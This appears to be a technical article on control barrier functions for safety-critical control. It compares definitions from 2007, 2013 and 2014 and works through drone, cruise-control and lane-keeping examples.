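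In the restated form, the theorem also needs the gradient condition from Nagumo's theorem, which the drone's h satisfies. To see why, let the system be ẋ = x + u, let the states between 1 and 2 be unsafe, and let h = −(x − 1)²(2 − x)² between 1 and 2 and h = 0 everywhere else. This h is continuously differentiable and meets all three requirements, because outside the unsafe set it is flat and both Lie derivatives are zero. The law then gives u = 0, and a system that starts at x = 0.5 drifts to 1 in 0.69 seconds and enters the unsafe set. Romdlony's proof concludes that h never falls, but it shows this only while the path stays outside the unsafe set.

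### What the feedback law does to the drone

The drone 2 m east of the pillar, in its westward wind of 0.5 m/s, has L_f h = −2 and L_g h = 4. With γ = 1, the law gives

u = (2 + √(4 + 256))/4 = 4.53,

so the drone flies east at 4.53 m/s although 0.5 m/s would be enough to hold its position. At the pillar's surface the law gives 2.56 m/s, and 10 m from the centre it gives 20.5 m/s. The command grows with distance because h is the squared distance, which gets steeper further out. A drone under this law would leave the pillar behind at an ever-increasing speed.

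A smaller γ lowers the commanded speed. With γ = 0.01, the command at 2 m is 1.14 m/s, and it approaches 1 m/s, twice the wind speed, as γ approaches zero. This drone cannot hover in place under the law for any value of γ.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns only the pillar. At 2 m, the definition allows any velocity with an eastward part of at least 0.5 m/s, whatever its northward part, but the formula gives just one of these velocities, regardless of where the drone is supposed to go. This mattered less in Sontag's setting because all inputs that make V decrease serve the same goal.

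### The two definitions side by side

Written in terms of h, the 2007 definition lines up with that of a CLF as follows.

| | Control Lyapunov function V | Control barrier function h, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Zero at the goal, positive elsewhere | Negative at unsafe states, nonnegative somewhere |
| Far from the goal | Must grow without bound | No requirement |
| Where the input has no effect | L_f V < 0, except at the goal | L_f h ≥ 0, except at unsafe states |
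| What some input can do | Make V fall | Keep h from falling |
| What follows | The system settles at the goal | The system stays where h ≥ 0 |

Control barrier functions keep the central idea of control Lyapunov functions. In both cases, a designer proposes a function, checks that a suitable input exists at each state, and can choose the controller later. The check leaves a family of acceptable inputs, as *Constrained control of input–output linearizable systems using control sharing barrier functions* (2019) points out for barrier functions.

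Researchers have since applied other Lyapunov techniques to CBFs. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2022) adapted backstepping, which builds a controller layer by layer for systems whose input acts only through a chain of intermediate variables. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) mentions work by Jang and Kim that uses CLFs to generate families of CBFs.

The frictionless spring with a motor shows why the change from a strict to a non-strict inequality matters. Its energy E fails the CLF test because, at the end of each swing, the motor has no effect on E and the drift does not reduce it. The teaching notes *Control certificate functions* use the same spring as an example of a CBF, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is 1 − 2E. Here ḣ = −2x₂u, and wherever the motor has no effect, the drift leaves h unchanged, which is enough to pass the 2007 test. With the motor off, the mass oscillates forever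 at constant energy, so it stays in the set where h ≥ 0 but never reaches the goal.

The two tests differ even more for the shopping cart. A cart has no drift, so L_f h is zero everywhere for every h, and every function with the right signs passes the 2007 test, but no differentiable function passes the CLF test. This is because a cart can remain safe by staying where it is, whereas parking it at a chosen spot takes a manoeuvre that no continuous rule can describe. Results about CLFs therefore do not necessarily indicate how hard the corresponding safety problem is.

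However, the non-strict inequality can allow large inputs far from the unsafe set. Both Lie derivatives of a 2007 CBF may vanish at any state outside that set. In a CLF this may happen only at the goal, so the small control property has to deal with only one point. In the earlier example ẋ = x + x²u, now with h = 1 − x, the states above 1 are unsafe. Both Lie derivatives are zero at x = 0, which the definition permits. But at x = 0.01, still far from the unsafe set, the feedback law with γ = 1 gives an input of about −200. The restated theorem contains no condition that prevents such large inputs.

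Barrier functions also lack an equally strong counterpart to Artstein's theorem, under which a system has a CLF if and only if suitable feedback can stabilise it. The nested circles example of Maghenem and Sanfelice shows that a system can be safe even when there is no continuous h that never decreases along its paths.

### Using a Lyapunov function to keep a system safe

A controller can always make a CLF V decrease, so a CLF can also be used to keep a system safe, without a separate function for safety. If the set where V ≤ c contains no unsafe states, a controller that makes V decrease keeps the system in that set, which is then forward invariant. Ames and colleagues accept that this works but call it overly restrictive.

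Suppose the drone's goal is 5 m east of the pillar's centre, and let V be the squared distance to the goal. The largest disc around the goal that stays clear of the pillar has a radius of 4 m. A drone 6 m north of the goal is safe, nearly 8 m from the pillar's centre, but it is outside the disc, so the argument does not cover it. The restriction also tightens as the drone nears the goal. Because V must keep falling, every smaller disc is forward invariant too, and a drone that has come within 3 m of the goal cannot go back beyond 3 m.

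No choice of V can enlarge the set to cover the whole area around the pillar, because that area has a hole in it. V would have to equal c at the pillar's surface and be higher inside, so it would peak somewhere within the pillar. The gradient is zero at a peak, so both Lie derivatives are zero and the CLF test fails. The drone's barrier function has such a peak, since −h = 1 − d² is highest at the pillar's centre, but this is allowed because the barrier test does not apply to unsafe states. A barrier function also does not require a goal state. Safety requires only that the set where h ≥ 0 be invariant, but the 2007 condition keeps every smaller set of the form h ≥ c invariant too. This stricter requirement came from the Lyapunov model, and the 2014 definition removed it.

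Barrier Lyapunov functions combine the two ideas differently. Tee, Ge and Tay (2009), in *Barrier Lyapunov functions for the control of output-constrained nonlinear systems*, used them for systems that have to reach a goal while one quantity stays between fixed limits. Such a function is zero at the goal and grows to infinity at the limits. If a position x has to stay between −1 and 1, an example is

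V = ½ ln(1/(1 − x²)),

which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 1.96 at x = 0.99, and infinite at x = 1. If the controller keeps V from rising, V can never exceed its starting value. That value is finite, so x cannot reach the limit.

Romdlony restates the general result for a state with one constrained part and one free part. The designer takes an ordinary Lyapunov function of the free part and adds a function that grows to infinity as the constrained part approaches its limits. The controller then keeps the sum from rising. Ren, Ge and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive control for parametric output feedback systems with output constraint*, applied the same reasoning to systems with unknown parameters. They showed that the barrier Lyapunov function remains bounded, which means the constrained output stays within its limit.

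This method works well when the constraint is a simple range and the goal lies inside it, as with a joint that has to settle at a given angle without reaching its end stop. Romdlony objects that it does not extend to unsafe sets of arbitrary shape, such as an obstacle in the middle of the workspace. Ames and colleagues object that it makes every level set of V invariant. In the single-position example, a system that starts at x = 0.5 can never move beyond 0.5, although the limit is at 1.

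## Why the 2007 condition was too strong, and what replaced it in 2014

Under the 2007 condition, a controller must pick an input that gives ḣ ≥ 0, however far the system is from danger. This is enough to keep the system safe but also rules out much harmless motion. The 2014 definition lets h decrease inside the safe set, as long as it does so more and more slowly as the system nears the boundary.

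### How the 2007 condition keeps every level set invariant

For any number c, the states where h(x) ≥ c form a superlevel set of h, often called a level set for short. The safe set is the one with c = 0, and larger values of c give smaller sets inside it. If ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, h never decreases, so a system that starts in any of these sets stays in it.

This holds for every c, including the current value of h, so h can never decrease. Safety only requires it to hold for c = 0.

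For the drone near the pillar, the level sets are the regions outside larger and larger circles. A drone that starts 10 m from the pillar's centre may never come closer than 10 m. If the wind carries it out to 20 m, it must stay at least 20 m away from then on. Either way, it cannot deliver a parcel to a point 5 m from the centre, although that point is 4 m from the pillar's surface.

Under this condition, a system can repeat a motion only if h stays constant throughout the cycle. When the system returns to an earlier state, h returns to its earlier value, and since h never fell on the way, it cannot have risen either. The drone could patrol around the pillar only in a perfect circle. If h measured the distance between a humanoid's feet, the feet could move apart but never come back together, which rules out walking.

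Xu and colleagues raise the level-set objection against the 2007 definition itself. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues call the 2007 condition "stronger than necessary" and say this motivated the modern version.

### An invariant interval that fails the test

A system with one state and no input is enough to show the problem. Let

ẋ = −(x − 0.5), with h = 1 − x².

The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. Every path moves straight towards x = 0.5 and settles there, so no path that starts in the interval can leave it. ḣ is 3 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, so the set also satisfies the condition in Nagumo's theorem, which only requires ḣ ≥ 0 at the ends.

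But h is highest at x = 0, and the system settles at x = 0.5. Between these two points h falls, because

ḣ = −2xẋ = 2x(x − 0.5),

which is −0.125 at x = 0.25. The condition ḣ ≥ 0 therefore fails, even though the system is in the middle of its safe set and heading for a safe resting point. The looser condition ḣ ≥ −0.2h³ holds on the whole interval:

| x | h | ḣ | Lowest ḣ allowed by −0.2h³ |
|---|---|---|---|
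| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 0.10 | 0.990 | −0.080 | −0.194 |
| 0.25 | 0.938 | −0.125 | −0.165 |
| 0.40 | 0.840 | −0.080 | −0.119 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0 | −0.084 |
| 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.375 | −0.017 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The set where h ≥ 0.9 is the interval from about −0.32 to 0.32, and the system leaves it on the way to 0.5. The sets where h ≥ c, for c up to 0.75, all contain the resting point and are invariant. The 2007 condition fails because it also requires the smaller sets around x = 0 to be invariant, even though the system doesn't need to stay in them.

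A different function for the same interval passes the strict test. It equals 1 minus the square of a fraction, which is the distance from x to 0.5 divided by the distance from 0.5 to the end of the interval on the same side as x. This function is zero at both ends, peaks at x = 0.5 and rises along every path. However, writing it down requires knowing where the system will settle. An engineer who wants to filter a learned policy usually knows the limits that the machine must respect but not where the policy will take it, so a condition that works with the obvious h is very useful.

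### Which functions qualify and which inputs remain

For a system with an input, loosening the condition can make more functions h qualify as control barrier functions, but it often adds few or none. It also gives the controller many more inputs to choose from at nearly every state.

If the inputs are unlimited, the condition only needs to be checked at states where the input has no effect on h. At those states, the 2007 test is L_f h ≥ 0, while *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the relaxed test as L_f h + α(h) > 0. The drone's h = d² − 1 already passes the 2007 test, so loosening the condition doesn't help here.

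To see a case where it does help, add a second coordinate to the earlier example and let the input control only that one:

ẋ₁ = −(x₁ − 0.5), ẋ₂ = u, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

Here L_g h = −2x₂, so the input has no effect on h along the line x₂ = 0. At the point (0.25, 0), ḣ is −0.125 for every input, however large, so h fails the 2007 test. It passes with the condition ḣ ≥ −0.2h³, because the values along this line match those in the table.

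Limits on the input have a similar effect. One example is ẋ = −(x − 0.5) + u, with h = 1 − x² again and an input of at most 0.1 in magnitude. At x = 0.25, the best input is u = −0.1, which raises ḣ from −0.125 to −0.075. No permitted input gives ḣ ≥ 0, even though the system is safe with no input. Since real actuators always have limits, this case is more common than the first.

Wherever h is positive and the input affects h, relaxing the condition moves the boundary between allowed and forbidden inputs by α(h)/|L_g h|. For the drone 2 m east of the pillar's centre, with α(h) = h, the boundary moves by 0.75 m/s. The 2007 condition required the drone to fly east at 0.5 m/s or more, while the relaxed condition also lets it fly west at up to 0.25 m/s. At the surface, where h = 0, the two conditions allow exactly the same inputs.

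This second effect matters more for a filter. A filter that enforced ḣ ≥ 0 would override the policy whenever it moved towards the pillar, even at 100 m, so it would hardly be minimally invasive. The function h would still be a valid CBF, so checking its validity would not reveal the problem.

### Barrier certificates that let h fall, 2013

Researchers who verify software-controlled machines had already loosened the same condition for systems without inputs. Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, kept the two sign requirements of a barrier certificate and changed the third. In the notation of h, theirs is

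ḣ ≥ λh,

where λ is a constant that the user picks. If λ = 0, this is the condition that Prajna and Jadbabaie used, which Kong and colleagues call "very conservative". If λ is negative, h may fall, but only in proportion to its size.

By the comparison lemma, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(λt). If h(0) ≥ 0, this bound keeps h from becoming negative, so only the set where h ≥ 0 has to be invariant. For a given λ, the search remains a convex problem that existing sum-of-squares software can solve.

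Kong and colleagues tried both conditions on the two-variable system for which Prajna's thesis prints a certificate. They searched for certificates of every degree from 2 to 10. With the old condition, the search succeeded only at degree 4. With the new one it succeeded at all nine degrees, for each of the three values of λ they tried. The simplest result, for λ = −1, is roughly

h = 0.86 + 0.87x₁ + 1.14x₂ + 0.24x₁² + 0.59x₁x₂.

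This function is about 2.7 at the centre of the starting disc and −0.3 at the centre of the unsafe disc. It has five terms, compared with eight in Prajna's, and no power above the second.

The comparison somewhat overstates the difference. A search that allows polynomials up to degree 10 also includes those of degree 4, so every search from degree 4 upwards included a valid certificate. The old condition's failures at degrees 5 to 10 must therefore come from the numerical solver, which Kong and colleagues mention as a possible cause of failure. Only the failures at degrees 2 and 3 could be due to the condition itself.

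A second test used a three-variable hybrid system from Prajna and Jadbabaie's work, in which a controller switches on and off. Earlier work had aimed to prove that one variable stays below 5 in magnitude while the controller is on. Kong and colleagues tightened the limit to 3.2 and found a certificate using their condition with λ = −1/5, but none using the old condition.

They also point out that the old condition is a poor fit for systems that jump back to the same state at the end of each cycle. In these systems, h has to return to the same value, as in the drone's patrol. They conclude that no certificate can exist if h also must not fall during a jump. Strictly, one could exist if h were constant around the whole cycle, but that is a severe restriction.

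A more negative λ lets h fall faster, which in theory is always better, but very negative values caused numerical problems, and Kong and colleagues recommend values between −1 and 0.

Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, replaced the product λh with a more general function of h. Their rule for which functions are permissible is close to the exact one that Konda and colleagues worked out later. Dai and colleagues mostly used conditions of the form

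ḣ ≥ −ah − bh²,

with a > 0. Kong's condition with a negative λ is the special case b = 0.

Their first example is the system ẋ₁ = x₁² − 2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂² − 2x₂, which starts within 0.1 of the origin and must stay within 0.5. The function h = 0.04 − x₁² − x₂², which describes a disc of radius 0.2, satisfies their condition with a = 1 and b = 2. Dai and colleagues prove that no polynomial of degree 2 satisfies Kong's condition here for any λ, because ḣ contains cubic terms, which outgrow the other terms far from the origin and are negative in some direction. The term bh² adds fourth-power terms, which outgrow the cubic ones.

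This is a correct proof about conditions that must hold on the entire plane, but the system never gets far from the origin. Within a distance r of 1 from the origin, the same h has

ḣ ≥ 2r²(1 − r) ≥ 0,

so it satisfies even the original condition of 2004 on every state that matters. If the search covered only the disc of radius 1, the example would no longer favour the looser condition.

Dai and colleagues also report that the solver can be wrong. In one case, it reported a feasible solution and no numerical errors, but a plot showed the system's paths crossing the supposed barrier towards the unsafe region. They recommend checking each certificate with exact algebra, which took their tool a few seconds for polynomials of degree up to 6 in fewer than five variables.

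The 2014 paper on control barrier functions cites neither work. Xu and colleagues, who include all three of its authors, cited them a year later and traced the relaxed condition to Kong. The longer journal version, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017), likewise says that the key idea of the earlier work was to keep a single level set invariant, and presents its own relaxation as similar. Aubin and Ögren had used ḣ ≥ −kh even earlier, so letting h fall was not new in 2014. The 2014 paper's contribution was to do this with a function that becomes infinite at the boundary, and to make the relaxed condition the basis of a definition for systems with inputs.

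### The reciprocal barrier function

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, took their starting point from the barrier functions of optimisation. Their first example is the logarithmic barrier

B = −log(h/(1 + h)),

and they then suggest a simpler one, B = 1/h. Both are small when the system is far inside the safe set and infinite at the boundary. At h = 3 the logarithmic barrier is 0.29, close to the 0.33 of 1/h, but at h = 0.01 it is only 4.6, while 1/h is 100. The journal version gave such functions the name reciprocal barrier functions.

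The usual way to keep B finite was to require Ḃ ≤ 0, as with barrier Lyapunov functions. The 2014 paper attributes this condition to Tee, Ge and Tay, not to Wieland and Allgöwer, and makes the level-set objection to it. The replacement is

Ḃ ≤ γ/B,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary B is small, so it may grow quickly. Near the boundary B is large and may hardly grow at all.

The formal definition covers more functions than these two. For a system without inputs, B is a barrier function for the safe set if there are class K functions α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that, wherever h > 0,

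1/α₁(h) ≤ B ≤ 1/α₂(h) and Ḃ ≤ α₃(h).

The first inequality makes B infinite at the boundary. The second keeps B finite inside the set and allows it to be large only where h is small. The third limits how fast B can grow, and this limit shrinks to zero at the boundary. For B = 1/h with Ḃ ≤ γ/B, the inequalities hold with α₁(h) = α₂(h) = h and α₃(h) = γh.

For a system with inputs, B is a control barrier function if it satisfies bounds of the same kind and if, at every state inside the safe set, some input u in the allowed set U gives

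L_f B(x) + L_g B(x)u ≤ γ/B(x).

If a controller always picks such an input, and its output varies with the state without jumps or infinitely steep changes, the system stays inside the set. The 2014 definition bounds B in terms of the distance to the boundary instead of h. The journal version returns to h and replaces γ/B with the more general α₃(h).

The definition refers to the allowed set U, so it covers actuators with limits, which the 2007 test left out. This makes the definition more realistic, but it also makes it harder to show that a given B qualifies, because with limited inputs it is no longer enough to check the states where L_g B = 0.

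### Why B stays finite

With the condition Ḃ ≤ γ/B, the proof takes two lines. The rate of change of B² is 2BḂ, which is at most 2γ, so B² grows at most in proportion to time:

B(t) ≤ √(B(0)² + 2γt).

The right-hand side is finite at every moment, so the system never reaches the boundary, where B would have to be infinite. But this bound grows without limit over time, so the system may move ever closer to the boundary.

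The 2014 paper proves the general case with the comparison lemma. First, the upper bound on B says that h is at most α₂⁻¹(1/B), where α₂⁻¹ is the inverse of α₂. Putting this into the growth condition gives

Ḃ ≤ α₃(α₂⁻¹(1/B)),

which one can write as Ḃ ≤ α(1/B) for a single class K function α. The lemma then compares B with a quantity y that starts at the same value and grows as fast as the condition allows, so that ẏ = α(1/y).

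It remains to show that y cannot become infinite in finite time. The paper substitutes z = 1/y, which gives ż = −α(z)z², and uses a standard result to show that z shrinks towards zero without reaching it. A more direct argument is that 1/y shrinks as y grows, so the growth rate α(1/y) never exceeds its initial value, and y is at most y(0) + α(1/y(0))t. Finally, since B is finite, its lower bound gives h ≥ α₁⁻¹(1/B) > 0.

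The theorem's guarantee lasts only as long as the system's path exists. The journal version notes that a path that goes to infinity in finite time can satisfy the condition up to that moment.

The other concerns the starting state. According to the 2014 theorem, the whole safe set is invariant, including its boundary, but the proof works only if B is finite at the start, so it covers only states where h > 0. For a counterexample, let a point move along a line in the positive x direction at speed 1, and let h = x²(x − 1). The safe set, where h ≥ 0, consists of x = 0 and all x ≥ 1. In its interior, where x > 1, h rises and B = 1/h falls, so B meets the definition. But a point that starts at x = 0, which is in the safe set, leaves the set immediately.

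The journal version corrects this by claiming invariance only for the states where h > 0. It also assumes that every boundary state has interior states arbitrarily close to it, which rules out isolated points such as x = 0 in the counterexample. Paths that start on the boundary then stay in the safe set too, because each is the limit of paths from nearby interior states, which all stay in the set.

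### The cubic condition on h

To compare the 2014 condition with the others, one can rewrite it in terms of h. If B = 1/h, then Ḃ = −ḣ/h² and γ/B = γh. The condition becomes −ḣ/h² ≤ γh, or

ḣ ≥ −γh³.

This is the condition in the table for the interval from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.2. The bound on B turns into

h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²).

In the one-dimensional example, a system that starts at x = 0 has h(0) = 1, and the bound on h after ten seconds is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The true value of h is 0.75 by then, because the system has practically reached its resting point.

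The cube makes the condition very permissive far from the boundary and very strict close to it. For the drone, setting γ = 1/9 allows the same speed at 2 m as the condition ḣ ≥ −h from the first drone table. The fastest permitted approach over ground is then as follows.

| Distance from centre (m) | h | With ḣ ≥ 0 (m/s) | With ḣ ≥ −h³/9 (m/s) | With ḣ ≥ −h (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8.00 | 0 | 9.48 | 1.33 |
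| 2.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |

At 3 m, the cubic condition lets the drone approach seven times as fast as the linear one. At 1.1 m, the cubic condition limits the approach speed to half a millimetre per second.

The bounds over time differ just as much. Starting from 2 m, the cubic condition guarantees that h is at least 1.73 after one second, 0.65 after ten and 0.21 after a hundred. Even if the drone approaches as fast as this condition allows, it is still 10 cm from the surface after a hundred seconds. Under ḣ ≥ −h, the guaranteed gap after ten seconds is less than a tenth of a millimetre.

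The strictness near the boundary depends on B and not just on γ. For the logarithmic barrier, Ḃ ≤ γ/B works out as

ḣ ≥ −γ(h + h²)/B.

With γ = 1 and h = 0.21, this condition lets h fall at a rate of up to 0.145, while the cubic condition with the same γ allows only 0.009. Two designers who follow the 2014 definition with the same safe set and the same γ can therefore build machines that behave quite differently near an obstacle.

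Ames and colleagues prove in their 2017 paper that some γ satisfies the cubic condition if the safe set is closed and bounded and ḣ is strictly positive all along its boundary. Since ḣ varies continuously, it is also positive in a thin layer just inside the boundary, where the condition holds for any positive γ. In the rest of the set, h stays above some positive minimum, so the ratio −ḣ/h³ has a largest value, and any positive γ at least that large satisfies the condition there. In the one-dimensional example, the largest value is about 0.16, at x = 0.31, which is why γ = 0.2 was enough.

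Both assumptions matter. Suppose that a joint approaches its limit with ḣ = −h, so the remaining gap h shrinks by 63% every second. The joint never reaches the limit, but ḣ is zero at the boundary instead of positive. The cubic condition would require h ≤ γh³, which fails when h is below 1/√γ. Even with γ = 100, it fails when h is below 0.1.

For an unbounded safe set, the same paper gives the system ẋ₁ = −x₂/2, ẋ₂ = 1 − x₁³, with h = x₂ − x₁². The safe states are those on or above the parabola x₂ = x₁². Then ḣ = 1 + x₁h, which equals 1 everywhere on the parabola, so the set is invariant. But on the curve h = 1, ḣ = 1 + x₁, which is −99 at x₁ = −100 and decreases without bound as x₁ decreases. The cubic condition therefore fails somewhere on this curve for every γ, as does any other lower bound on ḣ that depends only on h.

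## Pursuing a goal while staying safe: the quadratic program of 2014 and its rival

A barrier condition determines which inputs are safe, but it usually leaves many to choose from, and the controller also has a task to perform. In December 2014, two papers at the same conference in Los Angeles combined control barrier functions with control Lyapunov functions, so that one controller could pursue a goal and stay safe. Ames and colleagues kept the two functions separate and gave safety priority wherever they conflicted. Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana, in *Uniting Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2014), merged them into a single function.

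### From walking robots to a quadratic program

The first method grew out of research on two-legged robots. Ames, Grizzle and others had used CLFs to make such robots settle quickly into a regular gait. They required V̇ ≤ −cV, which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct). The min-norm controller, an older rule by Freeman and Kokotović, picks the input of smallest magnitude that satisfies this condition. For the earlier example ẋ = x + u, with V = x²/2 and c = 1, the condition at x = 2 is 4 + 2u ≤ −2. The min-norm input is therefore −3, compared with −4.83 from Sontag's formula.

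Because the condition is linear in u, finding the smallest input that satisfies it is a quadratic program. A simple formula also gives the answer when there is only one condition, but the program lets an engineer add further linear constraints, such as a torque limit for each motor. Ames and colleagues report in the 2017 journal version that such programs ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

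A barrier condition is linear in the input too, so it fits into the same program. The two conditions may conflict, though, and a program with conflicting constraints has no solution. The 2014 paper solves this with a slack variable δ, an extra unknown that measures how far the controller falls short of the required progress. In its simplest form, the program at each state is to minimise

u² + pδ²

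subject to

L_f V + L_g V u ≤ −cV + δ (the goal)

L_f B + L_g B u ≤ γ/B (safety).

The constant p sets how heavily the program penalizes falling short of the goal, and the paper also allows other quadratic objectives. Only the goal condition has a slack variable, δ, so as long as some input satisfies the safety condition, a large enough δ makes the whole program solvable.

Suppose the drone from the earlier examples is 2 m east of the pillar's centre, in the same westward wind of 0.5 m/s, and its goal is 3 m west of the centre. Let V be the squared distance to the goal, which is 25, and let c = 1. Without slack, the goal condition requires the drone to fly west at 2 m/s or more. With B = 1/h and γ = 1/9, the safety condition allows at most 0.25 m/s, so no speed satisfies both conditions. With p = 1, the solution is to fly west at 0.25 m/s and set δ = 17.5, so V falls at a rate of 7.5 instead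 of 25.

With p = 0.001, the penalty for giving up progress is so small that the drone flies west at only 0.18 m/s, and the safety condition makes no difference. The weight p therefore affects how strongly the controller pushes the drone toward its goal, but the barrier condition holds whatever the value of p. The drone in this example never reaches its goal. It slows down as it nears the pillar and stays behind it, which is consistent with the theorem, since the theorem guarantees only safety.

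### Cruise control

The 2014 paper tests the program on adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed on an open road and slows down behind slower traffic. The car is a point mass of 1,650 kg moving in a straight line:

m v̇ = u − F_r, with F_r = 0.1 + 5v + 0.25v².

The input u is the force at the wheels in newtons, F_r is the drag, and v is the speed in metres per second. A second car drives ahead at a constant speed v₀, so the gap D between the cars changes at the rate v₀ − v.

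The safety condition is the drivers' rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, or D ≥ v/2. With v in metres per second this becomes D ≥ 1.8v, which gives h = D − 1.8v. The goal is to reach a chosen speed v_d, with V = (v − v_d)². For comfort, the wheel force should not accelerate or brake the car at more than 0.3g, which is 2.94 m/s².

In the simulation, the car starts at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 100 m behind a car driving at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h), and its chosen speed is 24 m/s. The required gap is 36 m, so h starts at 64. The program needed the relaxed condition because the gap is closing at 6.11 m/s. If h were not allowed to fall, the car would have to brake immediately at 6.11/1.8 = 3.4 m/s². This exceeds the comfort limit, so with the limit in force the program would have no solution at the start. Even without the limit, h could never drop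 below 64, and the car would end up following at 89 m or more when 25 m is enough. With the paper's logarithmic barrier and γ = 1, the relaxed condition initially lets h fall at more than 200,000 m/s, so in practice it does not restrict the car until the gap is much smaller.

The plain gap rule doesn't take the braking limit into account. A car that obeys it at 24 m/s may be only 43.2 m behind the slower car, and braking at 0.3g would then break the rule before the speeds match. Ames and colleagues therefore subtract the distance that the car loses while it brakes down to the speed of the car ahead:

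h_F = D − 1.8v − (v − v₀)²/(2 × 0.3g).

This is the same idea as the stopping distance in Wolff and Buss's invariance control. At 24 m/s the extra term is 17.4 m, so the car needs a gap of 60.6 m. Full braking always satisfies the new condition, because without drag it makes h_F rise at 1.8 × 2.94 = 5.3 m/s at every speed, and drag makes h_F rise faster.

The new function requires a larger gap than necessary because it adds the whole braking loss to the gap required at the initial speed, even though the required gap shrinks as the car slows. Tracking the gap throughout the braking manoeuvre shows that 47.1 m would be enough at 24 m/s.

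The paper compares two cases:

- With the gap rule alone, the car approached its chosen speed until it came close to the slower car. It then dropped to that car's speed and kept the required gap, but it broke the force limits both when accelerating and when braking.
- With the adapted barrier and the force limits added, it satisfied every constraint. It took longer to reach its chosen speed, braked earlier and followed at a greater distance.

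The printed weight on δ, 0.00001, does not fit these results. With that weight, the program's formula would give an initial acceleration of about 0.01 m/s², and the car would hardly have sped up in the 20-second simulation. The journal version lists a weight of 100, for which the same formula gives 20 m/s². That is about twice the acceleration of gravity, which would explain why the first case broke the force limits.

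The simulated car followed exactly the equations that the controller used, and the car ahead never changed speed. The study therefore shows that the constraints can work together, but it gives little evidence of how the controller would handle real traffic.

### A braking lead car and a curved lane

The 2017 journal version lets the car ahead change speed and treats its acceleration as a disturbance with known limits. The barrier has to cover the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. In *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”*, Ames, Xu and colleagues derive two barriers for this case. The "optimal" one computes the largest shortfall at any moment while both cars brake. The "conservative" one keeps the 2014 simplification and has a much shorter formula.

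Suppose both cars can brake at 0.25g, the comfort limit in the new study, and the controlled car drives at 22 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s. The conservative barrier requires a gap of 118 m and the optimal one 82 m. In simulation, the controlled car kept the required gap and stayed within the force limits with both barriers, but it followed more closely with the optimal one. The group also ran the controllers on scale-model cars.

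The second new study is lane keeping. The car drives at a constant 27.7 m/s (100 km/h) on a curved road, and the input is the steering angle. An American lane is 12 feet wide and a typical car 6 feet, so the car's centre may move up to 3 feet, or 0.9 m, from the middle of the lane. Its sideways acceleration must stay below 0.3g. If the car is a distance s from the middle and drifting outwards at speed w, the barrier is

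h_F = 0.9 − s − w²/(2 × 0.3g).

A car that drifts at 1 m/s needs 0.17 m to stop drifting, so it may be at most 0.73 m from the middle. The strongest permitted correction keeps h_F constant, so a suitable input exists but with no margin for error. h_F also jumps when the sideways motion changes direction, so it isn't continuously differentiable, which the definition requires. The paper therefore imposes the 0.9 m limit separately. The simulated car stayed within both limits.

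In this study, lane keeping needs no Lyapunov function. An ordinary steering controller proposes an angle, and δ is the difference between that angle and the one the car uses. Penalising δ makes the program choose the permitted angle closest to the proposed one. This is already the structure of a safety filter, though later work replaced the conventional controller with a learned policy.

In the 2014 theorem, the program's solution varies with the state without jumps or infinitely steep changes, which the safety proof requires. The 2017 journal version narrows this claim by adding the assumption that the input affects B everywhere inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues also concede that they cannot ensure this smoothness once the program includes limits on the input, so the guarantee was incomplete for the version an engineer would use.

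*Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, still puts safety ahead of progress in the combined program. It warns that input limits or conflicting barriers can make even the safety condition impossible to satisfy.

### One function for both purposes

Romdlony and Jayawardhana wanted a controller that provably reaches its goal and provably stays safe. They put both requirements into one function W, the control Lyapunov-barrier function (CLBF), and fed it to Sontag's formula. Braun and Kellett restate the definition for a goal at x = 0. W is continuously differentiable, has a lower bound, and grows without bound as the state moves away in any direction. In addition,

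- W(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- W(x) ≤ 0 at some states
- L_f W(x) < 0 at every safe state except the goal where L_g W(x) = 0
- the safe states where W(x) > 0 form a region that does not touch the unsafe set.

The third requirement applies the CLF test only to safe states. If the controller keeps W falling, a path that starts at a safe state with W ≤ 0 cannot reach an unsafe one. The fourth requirement covers paths that start at a safe state with W > 0, in the same way as Romdlony's extension of the 2007 theorem.

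To build W, they take a CLF V and a barrier B in the sign convention of 2007, where B is positive at unsafe states, and set

W = V + λB + κ,

with constants λ and κ. One can picture V as a bowl with the goal at the bottom. Adding λB puts a hill on the obstacle, and a controller that always goes downhill should run around the hill to the goal.

Ames and colleagues object that this method provides no controller when the goal and safety conflict. In their cruise-control example, the car cannot safely keep driving at 24 m/s behind a car that drives at 13.89 m/s. The quadratic program slows the car to the lower speed, but no function W can exist, because it would imply that the car can safely reach 24 m/s.

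### Left or right of the obstacle

Braun and Kellett found a more basic problem. They proved that no CLBF exists if the unsafe set is bounded, such as a pillar that a drone flying at constant height must avoid. If one existed, Sontag's formula would give a continuous controller that steers the drone to the goal from every safe start, and no such controller is possible.

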